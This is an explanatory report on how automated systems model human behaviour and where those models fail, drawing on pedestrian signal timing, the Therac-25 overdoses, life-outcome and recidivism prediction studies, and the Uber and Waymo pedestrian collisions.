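# When automated systems misjudge people: why tests miss it and what to require before deployment

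## What does it mean for an automated system to model human behaviour?

Automated systems that deal with people depend on expectations about how those people behave. A pedestrian signal gives people a set number of seconds to cross the road. Welfare agency software infers from claimants' records whether they reported their income honestly. A medical chatbot answers a patient who may not have mentioned the symptom that matters, and a partly automated car relies on its driver to take the wheel in time. When the expectation is wrong, the system can harm someone even if every component works as specified.

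A behavioural model is any rule, learned function or unstated assumption by which a system guesses what a person is doing, wants or will do. Computer scientists usually mean something narrower. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, defines a model as a function that takes some part of an interaction's observed history and predicts the other party's next action, current goal or general class of behaviour, such as "aggressive". The system then plans around the prediction. A tutoring program may estimate what a student has misunderstood, and a self-driving car may predict what the vehicle ahead will do. The survey's definition fits software built to predict, but it misses cases, some of them fatal, in which nobody thought they were modelling anyone.

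### Three forms of behavioural model

The simplest model of human behaviour is a written rule, which can rest on a single number. Pedestrian crossings in the UK typically use an assumed walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, which gives about 4.2 seconds of green signal on a road five metres wide. *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?* (Western, Withall and colleagues, 2025) compared this assumption with the walking speeds of 1,110 people aged 65 or over, all with limited mobility, who had joined two trials of programmes to keep older people active. At their usual pace, they averaged 0.77 metres per second and would have needed 6.5 seconds to cross the same road. Only 17 of them usually walked fast enough to cross in the time given. The speeds came from a short indoor walk, and many people can hurry when they must, so the other 1,093 would not necessarily fail to cross in time.

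A learned prediction replaces the engineer's number with a pattern that software extracts from records. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes one that a local authority in England introduced to find older people at risk of falling. One program searches care workers' notes about their clients and lists the risks it finds. It counts the word "fall" in a note as a fall risk. A second program, trained on those lists, calculates the probability that a fall risk will appear in a person's notes within the next nine months. Staff remove people who have died, live in residential care or are under 65. A call centre then telephones everyone else who scored above a threshold and offers help such as exercise classes or a safety check of the home.

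A model of human behaviour is hardest to find when it is an assumption that nobody wrote down. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine gave massive, fatal overdoses to two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator, quick from long practice, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for edits only during the first part of that time. A correction made later in those eight seconds appeared on the screen but did not reach all of the machine's settings.

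After the first accident, the manufacturer's engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. The physicist had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it. The software depended on operators typing slowly, even if nobody had consciously assumed they would.

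### Four roles in which people meet a system

Some automated systems must act around people, as a driverless car does around pedestrians. These people have usually not agreed to the encounter, and the system has little information about them beyond their position and movement. It may have a second or two to respond.

An older person whose care notes are used to calculate a risk score is someone the system makes decisions about. There is more time in this case, but the system relies on records that other people wrote, often for another purpose. The person may never learn that the score exists, in which case they cannot correct it.

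A user supplies a system's inputs and acts on its outputs, so the designer has to guess what users will type, what they will leave out and how they will read the reply. If a human supervisor is assigned to watch the system and correct or stop it, the designer also has to guess whether that person will notice a fault, understand it and react in time.

One person can hold two roles at once. The Therac-25 operator used the machine and was the only person in a position to stop it. Leveson and Turner report that on the day of the first Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", showed a dose far below the one prescribed, and classed the stop as a low-priority pause. The operator had seen many harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed while the patient was trying to get off the table.

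Designers tend to picture users more clearly than the other people a system affects, and to picture those users as people like themselves. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, observed that robotics experts had developed most ways of interacting with robots for other robotics experts. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), a paper from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, calls it a natural inclination to assume that users will act as programmers do. It adds that many applications affect people who never use them. A team that tests its product only on users will learn nothing about these people, such as pedestrians near a driverless car or claimants whose cases a system assesses.

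### Five common simplifications

Some models leave out a behaviour altogether. Uber had programmed its self-driving car to recognise pedestrians in or near a crosswalk, but not jaywalking, according to MITRE. One of the company's test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A learned model can have the same gap when its builders do not know what people's decisions depend on. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the relevant factors are unknown and the modelling method cannot recover them from past observations.

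Averaging discards the variation in people's behaviour. An average over time can misrepresent someone whose circumstances change, as when an Australian welfare scheme treated people's annual earnings as if they were spread evenly across the fortnights of the year. A population average can also misrepresent people who are far from it. Even among the slow walkers whom Western and colleagues studied, the frailer half averaged 0.66 metres per second and the less frail half 0.87, so a crossing signal timed for the group's mean would still be too fast for most of the frailer people.

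A proxy is something measurable that is used in place of the thing one wants to know. The English care system is meant to prevent falls, but its model predicts whether a fall risk will appear in case notes. If someone falls at home and tells nobody, the notes won't mention it, while a conscientious care worker may record a risk for a client who never falls. Developers accept proxies because the real quantity is often expensive or impossible to observe, and a good proxy can work well enough. They need to know how often the proxy differs from the real quantity, and for whom.

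Many models also treat behaviour as fixed. Albrecht and Stone explain that early methods did so to avoid the added complexity of tracking change. In the plainest version, the probability of the next action depends only on the latest observation, whatever happened before it:

P(next action | whole history) = P(next action | latest observation)

Pedestrians do not fit this description. Living Streets, a British campaign group, says people will wait 30 seconds for a green signal before they start taking risks and crossing in moving traffic. What a pedestrian does next therefore depends on how long they have already waited. Behaviour also shifts over years, so assumptions about it can become outdated. Living Streets dates the assumed walking speed of 1.2 metres per second to the 1950s. A system can also alter the behaviour it predicts. If a navigation app recommends a shortcut to everyone, the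 extra traffic makes it slower. MITRE recounts that apps sent so many drivers through the residential streets of Leonia, New Jersey, that the town brought in fines for cars without a local tag.

The remaining simplification is to assume that people are rational or cooperative. In economics and computer science, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, make this assumption. They asked several models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles that people had already made. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational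 choice, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for people's real choices was 0.48.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, GPT-4o and human participants inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, and their inferences were almost perfectly correlated (0.97). Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the human expectation that others act rationally. Designers probably make the same mistake, so their intuition is a poor check on it.

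Those models are now old. Bini and Jin (2026) gave several families of language models a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions of preference, but often gave the rational answer on questions of belief. These results describe the models' own choices, though, and a model could choose rationally while correctly predicting that people will not.

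A designer doesn't have to assume that people are rational. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a robot's model of a person as a mixture. Part of the time, the person follows habit and social norms. The rest of the time, the person leans towards better options without reliably choosing the best. In that case, the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(β × Q(a)), where Q(a) is the value that the person expects from the action. If β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person approaches perfect rationality. Someone must still find out how often a given person acts out of habit and what value of β fits.

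Whether the assumption does harm depends on the setting. Classic chess programs planned against an opponent who never errs, so they missed some chances to exploit weak players but were safe against strong ones. A car is less safe if its software assumes that every pedestrian will act sensibly, because it most needs to anticipate the careless ones. Assuming that people will cooperate can cause a similar problem. The falls programme can help only people who answer the telephone and describe their difficulties frankly.

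### Counting the mistakes

A system that flags people can be wrong in two ways. It can flag someone when the thing it looks for is absent (a false positive), or fail to flag someone when it is present (a false negative). Moving the threshold for flagging reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, if the English authority lowered the score at which it phones people, it would miss fewer people at risk but call more who are not.

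The base rate is the share of a population in which the thing looked for is present. Precision is the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. About 30% of older adults living at home in England fall at least once a year, according to figures in *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*. If a system flags 90% of those who will fall and wrongly flags 10% of those who will not, then among 1,000 people it flags 270 of the 300 who will fall and 70 of the 700 who will not. Of the 340 people it flags, 270 will fall, so its precision is 79%.

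If the same system, with the same error rates, looks for something present in only 1% of 1,000 people, it correctly flags 9 of the 10 who have it and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Precision drops to 9 out of 108, or about 8%, so 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. The system still "catches 90% of cases", so a developer who reports only that figure is telling the truth but not revealing the drop in precision.

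Any fault in the proxy also carries over into these counts. If the developers of a falls model check it against later case notes, their count of false negatives leaves out any fall that the model missed and nobody recorded, so the model looks better than it is.

### When a simplification matters

Every model leaves something out, so an omission is not in itself a flaw. *Model Evaluation* (2020), an article in the philosophy of science, argues for judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose instead of by how completely it represents its subject. In the stronger of the two senses the article defines, a model is adequate if using it in a given type of situation is very likely to achieve the purpose. That depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how closely the model resembles the world. A walking speed of 1.2 metres per second might work well for estimating how many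 commuters can clear a junction in an hour, but be too fast for timing the pedestrian signal outside a clinic.

Fixing the problem does not have to involve modelling people in more detail. Western and colleagues suggest timing signals for a walking speed of 0.7 metres per second, which would give pedestrians about seven seconds to cross a five-metre road. This is still one crude number for everybody, but its errors mostly make drivers wait a little longer. Some British crossings instead use sensors to hold traffic until the road is clear, so they do not need to predict walking speed. The researchers caution, however, that this may do little to encourage slow walkers if the green signal still disappears early.

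The harm a software error causes depends partly on the rest of the machine's design. The Therac-20, the Therac-25's predecessor, contained the same software error. New students at a radiation therapy school in Chicago edited the settings in unexpected ways and kept blowing the machine's fuses, but independent protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner therefore put more weight on the decision to rely on software for safety than on the particular bug.

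The harm a mistake does also depends on the decision that follows. In the falls programme, a false positive leads to an unnecessary telephone call. If an authority used the same score to decide whose home visits to cut, a false negative could leave someone without necessary care, and an error rate that was tolerable for the calls might be indefensible.

Designers cannot settle all of this in advance. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) reviews the common explanation that systems fail because designers hold mistaken theories of their users. It finds this explanation incomplete because technology has its own limits and because looking only at design leaves out what users do once they have the system. An assumption that was harmless at release can become dangerous when people get faster at the task, as the operator in Tyler did.

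## How accurately can human behaviour be predicted?

A prediction about a person can be wrong because the model is poor, which better software or more training examples may fix. It can also be wrong because two people with identical records later do different things, and no model that uses only those records can correct for this. Anyone who wants to improve a system therefore needs to know how much of its error comes from each source.

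### Removable and irremovable error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, express the split as a formula. Let Y be the outcome, X everything recorded about a person, and f(X) the prediction. E stands for an average over many people, and Var for the variance, a measure of spread:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

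The left side is the expected squared error. On the right, the variance term is the irreducible error, which is how much outcomes differ among people with identical records. The remaining term is the learning error, which is how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for those people.

Suppose two students have identical records at age nine, but at 15 one has a grade average of 2 and the other has an average of 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which is wrong by one point each time, so the average squared error is 1. A worse model that predicts 3.5 has squared errors of 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Better modelling can remove the extra 0.25, but removing the other 1 requires recording information that distinguishes the two students.

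Recording more facts about each person lowers irreducible error, but it can raise learning error unless the number of people in the data grows too. Each new fact divides people into smaller groups with identical records, which leaves fewer examples from which to learn each group's average.

Researchers often report accuracy as R², which compares a model with the crude method of predicting the average for everyone:

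R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of predicting the average)

A model's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than predicting the average for everyone. An R² of 0.2 means the model's squared error is 20% smaller than the squared error from predicting the average. For one person that is a small gain, because the typical error shrinks by only about 11% (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89). If predicting the average typically misses a student's grades by one point, the model typically misses by about 0.9.

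### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Over nine years, researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and visited the families' homes. The resulting dataset held 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

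The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance, measured by a few survey questions), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. Teams could see the outcomes for half the families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

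*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports a best R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for each of the other four outcomes.

For comparison, the organisers built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This benchmark did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

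Errors in predicting eviction, job loss and job training were small for families who did not experience the event and large for those who did. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction, and warns that R² is hard to compare between events that are not equally common. A housing charity that used such a model to find families at risk of eviction would have made its largest errors on the families it most wanted to reach.

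The Challenge did not establish how much of the error was irreducible. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik doubted that a "magical 13,001st variable" would have made much difference, but was less sure about the effect of adding many more families. The teams' predictions were similar, which suggests that a better method would not have helped much with these data, but does not show how accurate predictions from a different dataset could have been.

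Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out what was missing from the data. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction, and the main interviewer did not know which children these were. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a predicted grade average of 3.06 and an actual average of 1.50. After the last data collection, when she was nine, her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy, Charles, did badly in the one term whose grades counted, when he was attending an online school from the basement and playing video games there. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

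Other causes were present before age nine, but the survey did not record them. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola later did better than predicted. Hennessey and her mother fought physically, but the lowest answer available on the survey was "not very close". Choosing it put her in the same group as children with much milder problems.

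These accounts are plausible, but they cannot prove what caused the grades. Another child might lose a parent and keep doing well at school, and people can usually find a reason for an outcome they already know. The interviews are better evidence of what the survey missed. The researchers found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because what mattered differed from child to child.

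Predictions can be inaccurate for individuals and still give good estimates for groups, as Lundberg and colleagues point out. A city might forecast how many families will need emergency housing next year, and budget for them, without being able to predict which ones.

### Reoffending scores and untrained people

US courts have used software called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid compared its predictions with those of people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018).

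In one study, 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and previous offences, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and the risk-assessment tool COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A simple formula that used only age and number of prior convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137 features. Police had rearrested 48% of the defendants, so predicting "no" every time would have been right in 52% of cases.

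Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few relevant facts and learned after every answer whether they were right, whereas judges read long, sometimes misleading files and may never learn whether the defendant reoffended. They therefore repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of cases, varying the feedback and the amount of information.

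Under the original conditions, people and COMPAS were almost equally accurate, at 64% and 65%. COMPAS was more accurate in the other three sets of cases. When the task was to predict arrest for a violent crime, which happened to 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they expected far more violence than occurred.

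Predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime gives the same 89% accuracy, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and software ranked defendants by risk. In one set of cases, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants rated as riskier contained 58% of those who returned, compared with an expected 50% under random sorting. The LSI-R, a widely used risk checklist, put 74% of those who returned in the riskier half, and the researchers' own statistical model put 80% there.

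The reply weakens the claim that such software is no better than an untrained person. It does not undermine the finding that a simple formula can match an elaborate product, because the researchers' own model, using the same few facts that participants saw, scored 68% on the original cases. It also does not show that software beats judges, since none of these experiments tested judges. Every score also relies on arrests or returns to prison as a proxy for reoffending, so a crime that the police never solved counts as good behaviour.

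### Larger records and newer models

Since the Challenge, researchers have gained access to the records of whole countries and to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) built a model called life2vec from Danish registers covering about six million people. It treats a life as a text in which each diagnosis, job or change of income is a sentence. The researchers used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, 11% above the best older methods.

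Savcisens and colleagues present this as evidence that detailed records make accurate predictions about individuals possible. But the result is only loosely comparable with the Challenge, because death within four years often follows recorded illness, while a job loss may have no similar warning in the records. Life2vec also did better for people with more health events on file.

A Dutch contest gives a more direct test. As Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict*, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They worked first with a survey in which the outcome was known for 1,382 people. Some of them then used government registers covering the full population of that age, about six million. The organisers scored them by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of actual cases that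 a model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 91% did, but it missed a third of those who had one. The best register model scored 0.59, and only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Births were less common in the register data, which lowers F1, but the survey model also predicted better when the organisers tested both models on the same people.

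Ensembles of decision trees, an established technique, beat newer methods with both kinds of data. On the registers, a version of life2vec and a language model trained on written life histories each scored 0.57. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A formula using only the answer to that question scored 0.64, better than most of the submitted models. When an outcome depends this much on people's plans, asking about those plans may improve predictions more than adding many more records.

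Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was unavoidable. They simulated a population in which everyone's age, relationship and intentions were known, and left only conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. Even then, the best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The true limit may be lower, because people also separate, fall ill or change their minds, or higher, if medical data can explain some of what the simulation treats as chance. Chance therefore accounts for part of the error, but the F1 of 0.76 is below the estimated limit, so predictions could still improve.

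Some evidence suggests that prediction has improved since the contest ended in 2024. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted the next type of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for a decision-tree method. It got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0%, so its advantage is mostly in timing. Entrants to the Dutch contest had to predict only whether a birth would occur within three years, so that skill would have helped them little.

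### Predicting choices

People's choices in psychology experiments might be easier to predict than their lives, because the situation is controlled and the options are few. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than psychologists' specialised models for each task did, in all but one experiment.

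Centaur's average gain over the specialised models was moderate. Binz and colleagues scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44 and the specialised models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57%. Centaur also handled some changes that were not in its training data, such as a new cover story for a familiar task or a third option where there had been two.

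Critics doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in a participant's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur beat those models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur largely did not follow this instruction, and it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks tested. Its predictions were better with the real instructions, so it does make some use of them.

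O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics also found Centaur recalling more digits and reacting faster than any human could. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

For a system designer, the objection that Centaur relies on people's earlier choices matters more than whether it thinks like a person. If someone tends to repeat choices, it is legitimate to use that habit to predict the next one. The method fails when there is no history to use, or when the situation changes enough that old habits stop applying. Designers face this problem when they want to know how people will react to a new product.

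Everyday behaviour is also much messier than behaviour in an experiment. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Given a user's profile and history, the models had to predict what the user would do next when shown, for example, a video or a product. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an overall score of 44.55. On yes-or-no actions such as liking or sharing, most models had an F1 of no more than 40%, and a longer history did not reliably help.

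The models erred systematically. They expected people to do more than they did, made different users too similar, and were too polite when playing dissatisfied customers. These errors matter to anyone who uses the models as test participants. The models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. They were also general-purpose models that, unlike Centaur, had no special training on human choices, so their low scores do not show what a purpose-built system could do.

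### Two seconds ahead and six years ahead

Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy for most life outcomes, except possibly over a very short time horizon, such as a day, or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. A pedestrian's position two seconds from now meets both conditions, because people can't move far in that time and usually continue roughly as before.

The error in a prediction of someone's movement can depend heavily on how far ahead the prediction looks. Suppose a car's software assumes that a walker will keep the same speed, but she speeds up or slows down by a metre per second every second. The error in her predicted position after t seconds is ½t² metres, which is two metres after two seconds but only 12.5 centimetres after half a second. If the car measures her position and speed again every half-second, it can replace the old prediction before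 the error grows large.

Centaur's main test allowed the same kind of correction, because the model was given each choice a participant made before it predicted the next one. In the Challenge, which allowed no such correction, teams predicted Bella's grades from what researchers knew when she was nine, and nobody updated the prediction after her father died. A new prediction at 14 could have taken his death into account, so the error was irreducible only for a prediction made six years ahead.

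The available data can have almost no predictive value over very long horizons. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) used basic social and demographic facts to predict how long people would live, and the best R² was 0.013. Most predicted ages at death fell between 76 and 82, so the model barely distinguished people who died early from those who lived long. Life2vec predicted survival over four years more accurately, but it also had health records, so the shorter horizon is not the only explanation.

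Designers can sometimes shorten the period a prediction has to cover. The English falls programme predicts nine months ahead, but if staff reran the model every month, they could use new care notes to correct outdated scores. This works when a score leads to a telephone call, which the authority can make later or repeat, but it helps less when a defendant has already spent months in jail because of a score.

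Constantly correcting predictions has limits on the road too. A new measurement helps only if the car still has time to brake, and when a child runs out from behind a parked van, the car has no earlier movement from which to predict the child's path. Average accuracy can hide such cases, as it hid the evictions in the Challenge.

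## What happens when driverless cars meet people who do not behave as expected?

The self-driving test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had time to avoid her. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and kept measuring her position until the car hit her. The car still failed to predict her path accurately, even though frequent measurements should make short-range predictions accurate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains why in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

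### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

Late in the evening of 18 March, Uber's software was driving a modified Volvo at about 44 mph along a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal for that class and the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the typical goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalking.

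The missing goal did not rule out a correct prediction. If the software kept recognising someone as a pedestrian, it could still extrapolate from her speed and direction and predict that she would cross. But each time an object's class changed, the software discarded the tracking history and began again, as if the object had only just appeared. The investigators' second-by-second table records how often this happened:

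| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the lane beside the car's, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
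| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but none of these predictions showed her crossing. When the software assigned her a new class, it usually had only a single position and no movement to work from, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, it was vehicle or bicycle, and the software predicted that she would follow the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around an object partly in the car's path. At 1.2 seconds, there was no longer room to steer around her.

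Uber knew that people crossed roads like this, but its software still did not account for it. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, where a car would brake violently for something that was not there. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

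If the danger remained after that second and the permitted braking could still prevent a crash, the car would brake. If braking could not prevent the crash, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

A rough calculation shows what the limit on braking meant in Tempe. For a car travelling at speed v with a deceleration of a:

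stopping distance = v² / 2a

With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second). At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 27 metres to stop. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted at once. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than the actual 39 mph.

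The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

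### The operator Uber relied on

Because its own braking was delayed and Volvo's was switched off, Uber depended on the operator to watch the road, recognise a hazard without an alert and react in time. Video from inside the car shows that for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. The last time was six seconds before the impact, and she looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman.

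Uber relied on human operators to make up for its software's poor model of pedestrians, but it also misjudged how those operators would behave. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention that sets in when people watch a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each car, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown what operators were doing.

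Uber changed all of this before it resumed testing. The revised software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and no longer delayed braking. Uber also left Volvo's system on and put a second employee in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show whether the delay had served a purpose at 45 mph.

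### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The taxi, which was empty and travelling in the opposite direction at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

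Like the woman in Tempe, she was not using a crosswalk. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that a crosswalk was available and a crossing guard was on duty (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). But she came out from behind a vehicle, which the woman in Tempe had not, so the car had little or no chance to track her first.

The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. Its preliminary findings place the collision in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not given the car's speed in the 15 mph zone, and a car accelerating gently can go from 15 to 17 mph in about 20 feet.

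The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, is investigating the broader question of whether the car was cautious enough, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A careful driver might slow down outside a school at drop-off time without having seen any particular child.

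### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo responded in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said that its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model. Waymo's description matches its reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober person who is already looking in the right direction. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo puts its software and NIEON through the same dangerous situations, in which someone else has created the danger, and compares how often each one crashes and how often the crash would injure someone.

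The model first calculates how long the driver takes to respond:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. It is short when a child suddenly runs out and longer when a car drifts out of its lane. Waymo's researchers estimated the relationship from real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. The company can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing *a*, much like choosing a group of drivers who react faster or slower. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, adds that the model driver then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum and can also steer away.

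A small change in response time has a large effect at these speeds. Suppose the car and the human both brake at 8 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the two-metre difference in roughly a quarter of a second. If this is about right, a driver who responded a quarter of a second sooner than the modelled driver would have done as well as the Waymo.

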